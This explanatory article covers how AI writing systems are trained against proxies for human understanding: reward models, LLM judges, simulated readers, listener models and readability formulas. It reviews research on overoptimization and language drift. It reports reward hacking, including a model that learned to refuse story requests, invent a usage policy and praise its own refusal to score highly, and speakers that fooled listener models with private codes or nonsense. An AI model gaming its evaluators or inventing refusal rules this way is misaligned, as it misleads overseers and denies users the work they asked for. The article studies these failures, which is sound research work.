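# Training AI against models of human understanding, and where those models differ from people

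## Why developers train against a model of the reader, and how that can go wrong

Much of what AI systems write has to make sense to someone, whether it is a summary of a medical trial, the steps of a calculation or a reply to a customer. Developers can train a system to write more clearly, but training needs a score for each of many thousands of outputs, and people are too slow and expensive to score them all. Developers therefore use a proxy, a cheaper score or model that stands in for human understanding, such as a readability formula or a second AI model that predicts how a reader would respond. A proxy works as long as the texts that score well are also the ones people understand well. Training can weaken that link, and developers need a human test, in which people read, use or check the output, to find out whether it has.

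The leaflet in a box of medicine is a convenient example because European law already requires testing it with people. The leaflet must reflect consultations with patients. Under the European Commission's guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency publishes as *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), patients must be able to find the important information, understand it and act on it. *Making leaflets clearer*, an article in a medical writers' journal, gives the pass mark as 90% of participants finding the information and 90% of those showing that they understand it, or about 16 people out of 20. The rule is still in force, and the Croatian medicines agency HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) refer companies to the same guideline.

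Suppose a company trains an AI system to rewrite its leaflets, and the system produces a hundred thousand drafts during training. The company can't test each draft on twenty people. Instead, it collects test results from real readers for a few hundred leaflets, trains a second model to predict from the wording how many readers would pass, and then trains the rewriter to produce leaflets with a high predicted pass rate. The predicted rate climbs from 70% to 95%, but the company still doesn't know whether patients understand the new leaflets any better.

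Developers usually train against a model of the reader because it costs less than using human readers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how researchers assess plain-language summaries of science, attributes the spread of automatic scores to the expense and slowness of human evaluation, which it describes as the gold standard.

### The parts of the set-up

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Fine-tuning continues this training on a narrower set of examples, such as difficult leaflets paired with good rewrites.

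Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without worked examples. The model, called the policy, produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train on many human choices between two outputs to predict which one people will judge better. It can also come from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. A simulator imitates the reader, producing the answers a patient might give to questions about the leaflet.

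The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of RL on a learned reward as fine-tuning with a different formula. The policy learns from its own current outputs, so the texts that the reward model has to score change as the policy changes. Over time, they can become unlike the texts the reward model was trained on.

### What a human test can measure

"Understanding" covers several things that a researcher can measure separately. For the leaflet they might be:

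- self-rating: the patient says how clear the leaflet was (perceived understanding)
- answering questions: the patient says how many tablets to take and when to stop
- reading speed: a clock or an eye tracker records how long the text takes
- spotting errors: the patient or a pharmacist notices that the maximum dose is wrong
- predicting behavior: the patient says what the drug will do if taken with alcohol, or, where the text explains an AI system, what that system will do next
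- acting correctly: the patient counts out the right tablets

Readability formulas, readers' ratings and tests of comprehension can disagree. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 people without medical training read summaries of biomedical research, some written by people and some by a language model. The readers rated the two kinds about equally for simplicity and coherence, but answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human-written ones. Readability formulas favored the model's summaries. A developer who trained on the formulas or the ratings would not have seen this problem. Readers who rated a summary higher also tended to answer better, but the link was too weak for the ratings to distinguish the two kinds of text. The result is less certain because the comparison includes all 1,346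 complete responses, only 459 of which passed the checks on attention and timing.

Whether a text counts as easier to read can depend on whether reading time is measured for the whole text or per word. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human articles with AI rewrites of them. The rewrites had shorter predicted reading times overall because they contained fewer words, but longer predicted times per word. Existing readability measures are also poor proxies for reading ease. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tested formulas, commercial systems and frontier language models against the eye movements of adult readers, and all of them predicted reading ease worse than simple properties of the words did.

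A 2006 study of prescription labels, which Lin summarizes for family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals*, concluded that patients who can read the instructions cannot necessarily take the medicine properly. A reader can also understand a leaflet that is false. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, found that summaries personalized by a language model raised both comprehension and perceived quality, but that the methods of personalization could also raise the risk of invented content. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, similarly warn about using users' opinions or artificial tasks to judge the explanations that systems give for their own decisions. A proxy that closely matches one of these measures may still miss another, so it matters which one the developer had in mind.

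### Why selecting on a score selects its errors

Even if the company has picked its measure and its predictor is right on average, a problem remains, usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. As *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts, Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, and the usual version today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

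The simplest form of the law is plain statistics. Let the true quality of a draft leaflet be X, with a normal distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor's score is X + Z, where Z is normal error with mean 0, independent of X. A draft can score high because it is good or because the error happens to favor it, and the drafts at the top of the list tend to have had both kinds of help. For a draft with score s, the expected true quality is

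s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error has variance 1, a draft that scores 3 has an expected true quality of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the error has variance 4, its expected true quality is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and the other 2.4 points are, on average, error. Part of that drop occurs because the noisier predictor gives more high scores. About 1 draft in 11 reaches 3 with the noisier predictor, compared with 1 in 59 with the other. If the company selects the top 1 in 59 drafts in both cases, a draft right at the noisier predictor's threshold scores about 4.7 and has an expected true quality of 0.95, still well below 1.5.

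This is disappointing but harmless. Expected quality still rises with the score, so stricter selection never makes the chosen leaflet worse on average, and a company that knows the error variance can discount its scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest kind to overcome. Its example is picking basketball players by height alone.

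The reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality (a power law with a thicker tail), the very highest scores come mostly from enormous errors, and the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top scorers.

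### Beyond the proxy's training data

Training makes the problem worse than selecting from a fixed set of drafts does, because it can produce drafts unlike any the predictor has seen. Suppose that in the original leaflets shorter sentences went with better understanding, because careful writers both wrote short sentences and chose the right content. The predictor learns to rely on sentence length. The rewriter can then keep shortening until it has cut "do not take this if you have kidney disease", while the predicted pass rate keeps rising. The error now depends on something the policy controls and has the same sign in every leaflet, so averaging over more leaflets doesn't cancel it as it would independent noise. This is called extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the behavior changes sharply once optimization leaves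 the familiar range.

A proxy's accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how well it works as a training target. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using LLM judges of short stories. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training against the verdict-only judges produced better policies, according to a larger reference judge. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. The reference judge was itself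 a model that had learned from Reddit votes.

### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the proxy score after the true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. The standard measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and watched both scores. The large model's score went up and then down. Under RL it followed approximately

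R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the true reward (the large model's score) relative to the starting model. The distance d measures how far training has moved the policy from the starting model, and is zero before training. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied each output's probability. Since log 1 = 0, α is the reward at distance 1. β sets how quickly the benefit of moving further declines. Gao and colleagues associate α with the regressional effect and attribute β mostly to the extremal effect.

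The reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, about 2.7 times as far. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, and by d ≈ 7.4 the policy is no better than the model it started from. The proxy score is still rising at that point, so developers can't detect the decline from it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more training. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh labels as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining add β·d·log k to the formula, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing overoptimization with diminishing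 gains.

The experiments used GPT-3-era models, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. It finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimization brings no gain and risks harm. Extra data helps very slowly. Taken at face value, the result means that doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

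Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation, a logarithm 99.0% and a straight line 57.1%. These fits are good evidence that the growth is slow, but much weaker evidence that it follows a square root. The experiments only selected the best of many ready-made answers or reweighted them. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to later work.

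All of these studies use another model in place of people. Gao and colleagues state explicitly that this leaves out a further gap, between the labels people give and what they want. For example, a patient may call a leaflet clear and still take the wrong dose.

### Three findings to keep apart

Research on these proxies can show that a proxy differs from people, that gains on the proxy do not transfer to people, or that training teaches the policy to exploit the difference. These results are easy to confuse. A proxy can differ from people and still be good enough to improve a text. Gains can also fail to transfer because of noise, as in the worked example, even when the policy has not learned to exploit the difference.

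In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a set-up for science news much like the leaflet one. Their simulator is a general language model prompted to act as a reader, write down what it remembers of an article, and answer comprehension questions from those notes. Without any training, they showed that it differs from people by having it and a group of students answer the same questions. The crudest version of the simulator answered far more accurately than the students and never chose "I do not know." The full version was much closer to the students overall, but its learning gains still correlated with theirs at only about 0.26.

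After training against a simulated reader, developers need to test on people again to find out whether the gains transfer. Soós and colleagues used a simulator to choose training articles for a news generator, then tested people on the generator's articles. Readers got 88.1% of the questions right, against 85.5% for articles from a rival generator. About half of that lead existed before they read anything, and the raw gains in knowledge were not significantly different (45.7 points against 44.6). A measure that adjusts for how much each reader had left to learn narrowly favored the new articles. The rival was also a different kind of system, so some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning rather than the simulator. Readers still preferred the new articles in 87% of direct comparisons, a much wider margin than in the learning scores.

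Soós and colleagues did not test whether training leads a model to exploit the simulator. They only filtered articles, and they warn that optimizing directly against the simulator could fit its quirks. Evidence of exploitation has to be either a proxy score that rises during training while the human measure falls, or a feature of the outputs that raises the proxy score but is useless to people. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned to do it. Trained against a judge that reasons before scoring, the model learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add a note assessing its own refusal as appropriate. On a public benchmark's creative-writing tasks,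 with GPT-4.1 as judge, these responses beat those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran no test with users, but it is hard to imagine someone who asked for a story being satisfied with such a response.

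## Image descriptions trained to be understood by a learned listener

Understanding is unusually easy to measure when a reader has to use a description to pick one picture out of several. The choice is right or wrong, and people and models can take the same test, which researchers call a reference game. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained models at DeepMind to describe pictures to a learned listener, then tried the descriptions on people. The models were tiny by today's standards and wrote short sentences about cartoon scenes, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But the design was very clean, because the researchers tested the speakers with the listener they had trained with, a second listener model, and people.

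### How the game works

Each round uses two pictures, a target and a distractor. The speaker model produces a sentence about the target. The listener model receives the sentence and both pictures, with neither marked as the target. It turns the sentence and each picture into a list of numbers and picks the picture whose numbers best match the sentence's. The speaker learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right pick and −1 for a wrong one.

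For the difficult test set, Lazaridou and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of similar pictures, so guessing succeeds half the time. In a trial of 50 rounds, people who received a random human-written caption of the target chose the correct picture 81% of the time. Their accuracy was 97% when another person had picked the caption while looking at both pictures. A good speaker therefore has to mention something that differs between the pictures, as well as use correct English.

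A joint listener is trained alongside the speaker, so each adapts to the other's habits, while a frozen listener is trained beforehand and then kept fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues trained their frozen listener on human captions, choosing for each target image the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

### Scores with models and with people

The table gives success rates on the difficult pairs for speakers trained with a joint listener. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human annotations for each speaker.

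| Speaker | Joint listener | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Captioning and reward together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "Product of experts" reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Noisy channel" reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

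The reward-only speaker started with 100 meaningless symbols and no training on English. The speaker and listener developed a code that worked almost perfectly between them, but people who saw the messages could only guess.

Reward fine-tuning, which is closer to what developers do now, took a captioning model that had already learned from human captions and trained it further on the listener's reward. Success with the joint listener rose from 0.77 to 0.82, but success with people fell from 0.78 to 0.62. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, made the drop with people smaller but did not prevent it.

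The noisy channel reranker leaves the captioning model alone. It draws 20 captions of the target from that model and outputs the one with the highest value of

p(target | caption, both pictures) × p(caption | target).

The first factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target, and the reward trains only this part. The second is the probability that the captioning model assigns to the caption. Reranking limits how much more likely a caption can become, while fine-tuning does not, and this limit probably explains much of reranking's success with people. Choosing among 20 samples can make a caption at most 20 times as likely as before, so nonsense that the captioning model almost never produces stays rare.

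Lazaridou and colleagues found that the frozen listener's score significantly predicted human success. Across the 13 speakers for which they report all three scores, the correlation with human success is about 0.84 for the frozen listener and about −0.2 for the joint listeners, so the joint listeners' scores were no guide to how well people would do.

### Three kinds of language drift

Training a model on a listener's reward can cause language drift, in which the model's language moves away from human usage. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift.

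- **Structural drift** affects grammar and fluency. Without a KL penalty, the fine-tuned speaker produced strings such as "it is camping camping". A separate language model can detect this because it gives such strings a very low probability.
- **Semantic drift** affects what words refer to. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. The sentence is grammatical but false, and a comparison with the picture or with human captions can expose it.
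- **Pragmatic drift** affects what the listener concludes from a sentence that is both grammatical and true.

In the example of pragmatic drift, the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the joint listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence, though fluent and accurate, had come to mean something more specific to the two models, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target's pixels were darker.

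They studied this on its own by restricting a reranker to human-written captions of the target, so every message was fluent and accurate regardless of training. When training could adjust only the reranker, the joint listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When it could also adjust the speaker's image network, the scores were 0.92 and 0.90. When it could adjust both models' image networks, the scores were 0.96 and 0.88. People's score fell by only four points, but checks of grammar or accuracy would have missed the drop because every caption would have passed.

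### Exploiting a frozen listener

A frozen listener cannot learn a private code, but a speaker can still learn which inputs the listener misreads. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with the frozen listener supplying the reward. When the listener was only an evaluator, its scores matched human scores exactly for the product-of-experts reranker (0.81) and the speaker trained on captioning and reward together (0.71). After retraining, the reranker scored 0.93 with the frozen listener but only 0.86 with people, an overestimate of 7 points. The other speaker scored 0.80 with the listener and 0.68 with people, an overestimate of 12 points, though the drop in its human score was small enough to be noise. For the noisy channel reranker, the listener and human scores were close, at 0.88 and 0.87.

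The failure can be much worse with a large vocabulary. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained speakers to identify one of three images of colored shapes for a frozen listener. A speaker limited to the 15 word-like units found in ordinary descriptions of the shapes succeeded 80% of the time with new listeners. A speaker that could use the 51,000 units of GPT-2's vocabulary scored 98% with its training listener but about 36% with new ones, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only about 1% of its output came from the vocabulary of shapes and colors. It still scored 94% with the training listener on new images, so testing on new images without changing the listener would have missed the failure.

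Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. The listener was trained on sensible descriptions, but it also gave nearly all the probability to one image when it received strings unlike any of them. The speaker only had to find strings for which that image was the right one.

Their remedy is an ensemble, a group of listeners trained from different starting points on different parts of the data. The speaker's reward depends on the average of their probabilities:

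L(t | u) = (1/n) Σ Lⱼ(t | u),

where t is the target, u the message and n the number of listeners. All the listeners understand "blue circle" in the same way, so the average stays high. For nonsense, each may be certain of a different image. With three images the average is then near 1/3, and the training loss, −log L, is about 1.1 instead of close to 0. The speaker gains little from a string that fools only one member.

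As the ensemble grew to 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new ones closed. The share of ordinary shape and color vocabulary rose to about 48%, so the drift shrank but did not disappear. Imitating an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single listener takes less compute, but it did not help. Wang and colleagues tested only on other model listeners, which could share errors that people don't make. Another option is to retrain the listener between rounds, as researchers have tried with small verifiers for mathematics.

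The clearest evidence of how closely a speaker can fit a listener's peculiarities comes from experiments that reward it for doing so. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) rewarded a speaker when one frozen listener identified a photograph and a second, which saw the images in grayscale, did not. The speaker stopped naming objects and described colors instead. For example, a caption about a cyclist with a new bike became "a red and white". Both listeners ended up much less accurate than at the start, because color alone identifies a photograph poorly, but the gap between them grew, and the reward depended only on that gap.

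### Using a listener to choose between instructions

A listener model can help people a great deal if a system uses it only to choose among sensible candidates. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, built a pragmatic speaker, meaning one that takes into account how its audience will interpret a message. A base speaker proposes 20 versions of an instruction. For each, a listener model estimates the probability that a reader would carry out the intended actions. The system picks the version with the highest value of

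P_listener(actions | instruction)^λ × P_speaker(instruction | actions)^(1−λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the listener counts. Fried and colleagues kept the second factor partly because a listener's scores may be unreliable on ungrammatical text. Both models were ensembles of ten.

Online workers then followed the instructions for 50 tasks in each of four settings. Reasoning about the listener raised their success rate from 63% to 75% in a maze of corridors, from 29% to 75% in mixing colored liquids, from 31% to 69% in moving figures around a scene, and from 60% to 88% in rearranging shapes. With instructions written by people, the success rate in rearranging shapes was only 66%. A typical improvement was saying where to put a shape back, which both the base speaker and a human writer had left out. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but gains of 12 to 46 points are large. In the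 corridors, BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human-written text, fell from 12.0 to 10.8 even though workers succeeded more often.

*On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test, navigation through photographs of real buildings. It recorded 11,886 attempts by people to follow written routes. People reached the goal 75% of the time with human-written instructions, 42% and 48% with instructions from two learned generators, and 44% with those from a simple template system. Even human instructions with their landmarks swapped around did better than the generators, at 51%. Yet researchers had widely used these same generators to produce training data for navigation models, which improved those models considerably. Text that is useful to a machine follower can therefore be poor directions for a person.

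Scores from machine followers also correlated only weakly with human success. On individual instructions, Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.2 to 0.25 for three machine followers. The researchers' own model for scoring whether an instruction fits a route did about as well, and they recommend it as a possible RL reward. With a correlation this weak, a policy could raise its score a lot without helping anyone find their destination.

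Two years later, a separate group, Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), tested listener ensembles with people in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*. Listener models chose among 11 instructions from each of three speaker models, and people followed the chosen instructions. The researchers scored each person's path out of 100 for how closely it matched the intended one. Using a single listener model to choose changed the three speakers' scores by +1.2, −5.5 and −3.2 points. Ensembles of ten listeners, of a different design, raised the best speaker's score from 49.4 to as much as 57.3. When people ranked the candidates instead, all three speakers scored between 73 and 76, slightly above human-written instructions. The candidates usually included good instructions, but the listener models failed to choose them.

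The reason seems to be the one Wang and colleagues identified. The listeners had trained on human-written instructions, and their paths matched people's less closely when the instructions were machine-written. One listener's paths scored 65 points for agreement with human paths on human-written instructions and 43 to 52 on machine-written ones. Only one person followed each instruction, and some of the ensemble gains were not statistically significant, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

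### Longer descriptions and the reader's effort

More recent experiments use much larger models that already write fluent English, and the first problem is often length. A listener model doesn't get tired of reading, so a reward for success alone gives the speaker no reason to be brief. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a small language model when a frozen listener could answer questions from the model's summary of a passage. The summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%, and became closer to plain copies. With a strong penalty on length, the model switched to a telegraphic style that left out function words. This was predictable, because removing such words from the original passages had barely reduced the listener's accuracy. Nobody tested whether people found the telegraphic summaries harder to understand.

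Rewarding a model for messages that are both successful and short can work very well when the listeners are people. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, 2025) had Google's Gemma 3 play games in which it described the same four images several times to a model listener. They trained it to prefer the shortest message that had worked over longer or unsuccessful ones. With human listeners and photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game and success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster. A speaker trained only on success was more accurate overall, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game.

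These shortened messages are also a kind of private code. Unlike with "Mike has a hat", the human partner is present while the code develops, and learns after every guess which image was correct. Someone who joined at the last round might do much worse.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to make the listener more humanlike by training it on eye-tracking recordings to predict where a person looks in a photograph as each word of a description arrives. They rewarded a speaker with 7 billion parameters according to whether, or how directly, the predicted gaze reached the target. In tests with 586 people, the original model's descriptions averaged 15.4 words and succeeded 75.2% of the time. One gaze-trained speaker succeeded 80.0% of the time with an average of 9.5 words. Another averaged only 4.0 words and succeeded about as often as the original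 model, at 75.5%, but no single speaker matched both the 80.0% success rate and the 4.0-word average. Training with a listener that only pointed to its final choice produced the highest success rate among the trained speakers, 86.0%, but descriptions averaged 18.1 words. Human descriptions averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time.

Wright and Suhr also scored the speakers with a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on a measure that combines success and brevity. Qwen was not used in the training, but its ranking of the speakers still differed from people's. The speaker that scored highest with Qwen was trained with gaze and averaged 4.2 words. It ranked only fifth with people, who understood it slightly less often than they understood the original model. Wright and Suhr report a similar problem with a speaker trained without gaze, which did well with Qwen and worse with people.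 Very short descriptions leave more for the listener to infer, and models and people may infer different things.

Models may do this filling in best when the speaker and listener are the same model. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to identify which of ten invented flags a GPT model was describing. They succeeded 85% of the time with five-word descriptions and 43% with one-word descriptions. As the listener, GPT did better than the people in both conditions, although it and the speaker had not agreed on a code.

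## Readability scores used as training rewards

A readability formula is a much cruder proxy for human understanding than a listener model, which has to make some use of the text it receives. The formula turns counts of words, syllables and sentences into a school grade, whether or not the text makes sense. It takes very little computation, and researchers rely on it heavily. *Evaluating the Evaluators* surveyed 18 papers on plain-language summaries and found that the Flesch-Kincaid grade level was the most popular measure. A biomedical summarization competition, which had 53 participants in 2024, also used it. Some researchers have also trained models on scores of this kind.

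### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

The formula is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The formula's result is supposed to be the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand the text. Formulas like this one come from fitting a line to people's scores on reading tests, so they did once predict comprehension, at least for texts written without the formula in mind.

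Suppose a medicine leaflet contains this sentence:

> Swallow two tablets with warm water, never swallow more than four daily, do not drink alcohol during treatment, stop if your stomach becomes painful, and keep them away from children.

A sentence with 30 words and 45 syllables has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.39 × 30 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 13.8, which is university level. If the sentence is made of five six-word clauses separated by commas, replacing the four commas with full stops lowers the grade to 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.5, about right for a ten-year-old, without changing any words. The five short sentences may be slightly easier to follow, but surely not by nine years of schooling.

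Simpler vocabulary alone could not have lowered the grade this much, because the original sentence would still score 7.9 if every word had one syllable. A model rewarded for a low grade will therefore tend to learn to split sentences before it learns to use plainer words. The formula also does not measure meaning. Deleting "not" from the advice about alcohol changes the score of the five-sentence version by about 0.1, and shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change it at all.

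Flesch Reading Ease also uses sentence length and syllables per word, but its scale runs from roughly 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning easier text. The Automated Readability Index (ARI) counts characters instead of syllables, and the Dale-Chall score counts words missing from a list of familiar words.

### From a score to a reward

One way to limit the damage is to reward a model for hitting a particular level instead of for making the text as easy as possible. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, did this for summaries of news articles. Their reward is a bell curve around the requested score:

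R = exp(−(r − t)² / 2σ²),

where r is the summary's Flesch Reading Ease, t is the target and σ is 10. A summary exactly on target earns 1. A miss of 10 points in either direction earns 0.61, a miss of 20 earns 0.14 and a miss of 30 earns 0.01. Since overshooting costs as much as undershooting, the model has no incentive to keep simplifying past the target. The reward still doesn't depend on how the model gets there or what it leaves out on the way.

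Ribeiro and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from examples to write at a requested readability level, then trained it further with RL. They also asked crowd workers to compare three summaries of the same article and pick the most and least readable, or the most and least informative. They converted 1,000 of these comparisons into ratings like those used in chess, starting at 25. The table gives the values before and after RL.

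| Target Flesch score | Actual Flesch score | Readability rating | Informativeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (11-year-old) | 67.6 → 77.8 | 33.4 → 34.7 | 21.2 → 7.9 |
| 70 (middle school) | 57.7 → 64.7 | 23.3 → 31.1 | 29.0 → 21.8 |
| 50 (high school) | 48.4 → 53.5 | 22.8 → 29.5 | 31.9 → 23.7 |
| 30 (college) | 41.1 → 43.8 | 25.4 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 26.1 |

People found the summaries more readable after RL, so part of the gain transferred. At the easiest level, however, the Flesch score rose by 10 points while the readability rating rose by only 1.3, well within the ratings' margin of error. Informativeness fell sharply to 7.9, by far the lowest of the 18 kinds of summary compared. The ratings also match the formula only loosely. After RL, the easiest and hardest summaries differ by 34 points on the Flesch scale but by less than 5 in rated readability.

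Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a method that needs no further training. As the model writes, it generates possible continuations and favors words that lead to the requested score. This method missed the target by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 11.8 for RL. But its easiest summaries scored 0.54 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 0.58 after RL and 0.63 for the starting model. Matching the formula more closely seems to have made the summaries less accurate. Nobody asked the crowd workers questions about the articles, so the experiment measured perceived readability, not comprehension.

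In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) wanted to make scientific abstracts accessible to people without a college degree. They first trained a model with 2 billion parameters using the Automated Readability Index (ARI) as the reward. The model learned to shorten abstracts severely, sometimes to a single sentence. Training was also unstable, and the outputs kept much of the jargon.

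The researchers then replaced the formula with two separate rewards, one for shorter sentences and one for more common words. The word reward uses the natural logarithm of how often a word occurs per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. They gave the word reward a weight of 4 and tried weights between 0.05 and 0.2 for sentence length. Even at 0.2, shortening the average sentence by one word adds no more reward than making the words about 5% more common. When they raised the sentence weight to 0.5, training collapsed within a few hundred steps, much as it had with ARI.

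On 200 test abstracts, the model trained on ARI and the best model trained on the split reward reached almost the same ARI grade, 12.6 and 12.5, down from 15.5 for the starting model. The ARI model lowered its grade mainly by shortening its average sentence from 20.6 words to 16.4, and its words were hardly more common than before. The split-reward model's sentences averaged 17.7 words, and its words were about 1.6 times as common as the starting model's. Its rewrites are probably better for someone who struggles with jargon, but the ARI grades don't show this.

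Wang and colleagues also used a KL penalty, because without one the model could earn a high word reward by repeating "is". They chose by hand when to stop training, because the scores tended to level off and then shift abruptly as the outputs gained readability but lost meaning. For each reward, they report the last version before that shift. They checked 5% of the outputs themselves for fluency, accuracy and completeness. No lay readers took part, so their claim that the abstracts reach "a high school level" rests only on the readability formulas.

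A reward can also push a model toward longer text. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used SARI, a score for how closely the words a system adds, deletes and keeps match a human-written simplification. Their starting model sometimes kept writing until it hit the length limit. These outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut short, because extra text has more chances to match phrases in the human version.

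To prevent the model from learning to ramble, the researchers multiplied the reward by

exp(−4 × excess words / words in the human version)

whenever an output was more than five words too long. Ten extra words on a 20-word sentence cut the reward by 86%. They added another penalty for copying the original unchanged. During training, the share of outputs long enough to trigger the length penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

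Training on English examples raised the SARI simplification score on Catalan sentences simplified by experts only slightly, from 43.3 to 44.5. Training on Catalan or Spanish translations of those examples made no significant difference. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues ran no test with readers, and they acknowledge that SARI correlates poorly with human judgments. They also used SARI as the training reward, so their evaluation can't show whether the sentences became easier to understand.

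### Comparing the scores with eye movements

These systems would be less worrying if the scores measured reading difficulty well. The most careful test is *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, which recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers, as they read articles from the *Guardian*. Language teachers had rewritten each of the 162 paragraphs in simpler English, and about 106 people read each version. The recordings showed how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped, and how often their eyes jumped back.

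Comparing two versions of the same paragraph removes the effect of topic. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much easier the simplified version was to read and how much its readability score improved, then correlated the two. They tested 20 scoring methods, including six traditional formulas, two commercial systems that schools use, and language models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the correlations were low, and many were not statistically significant. Newer methods were no better than older ones, and the commercial systems did especially badly.

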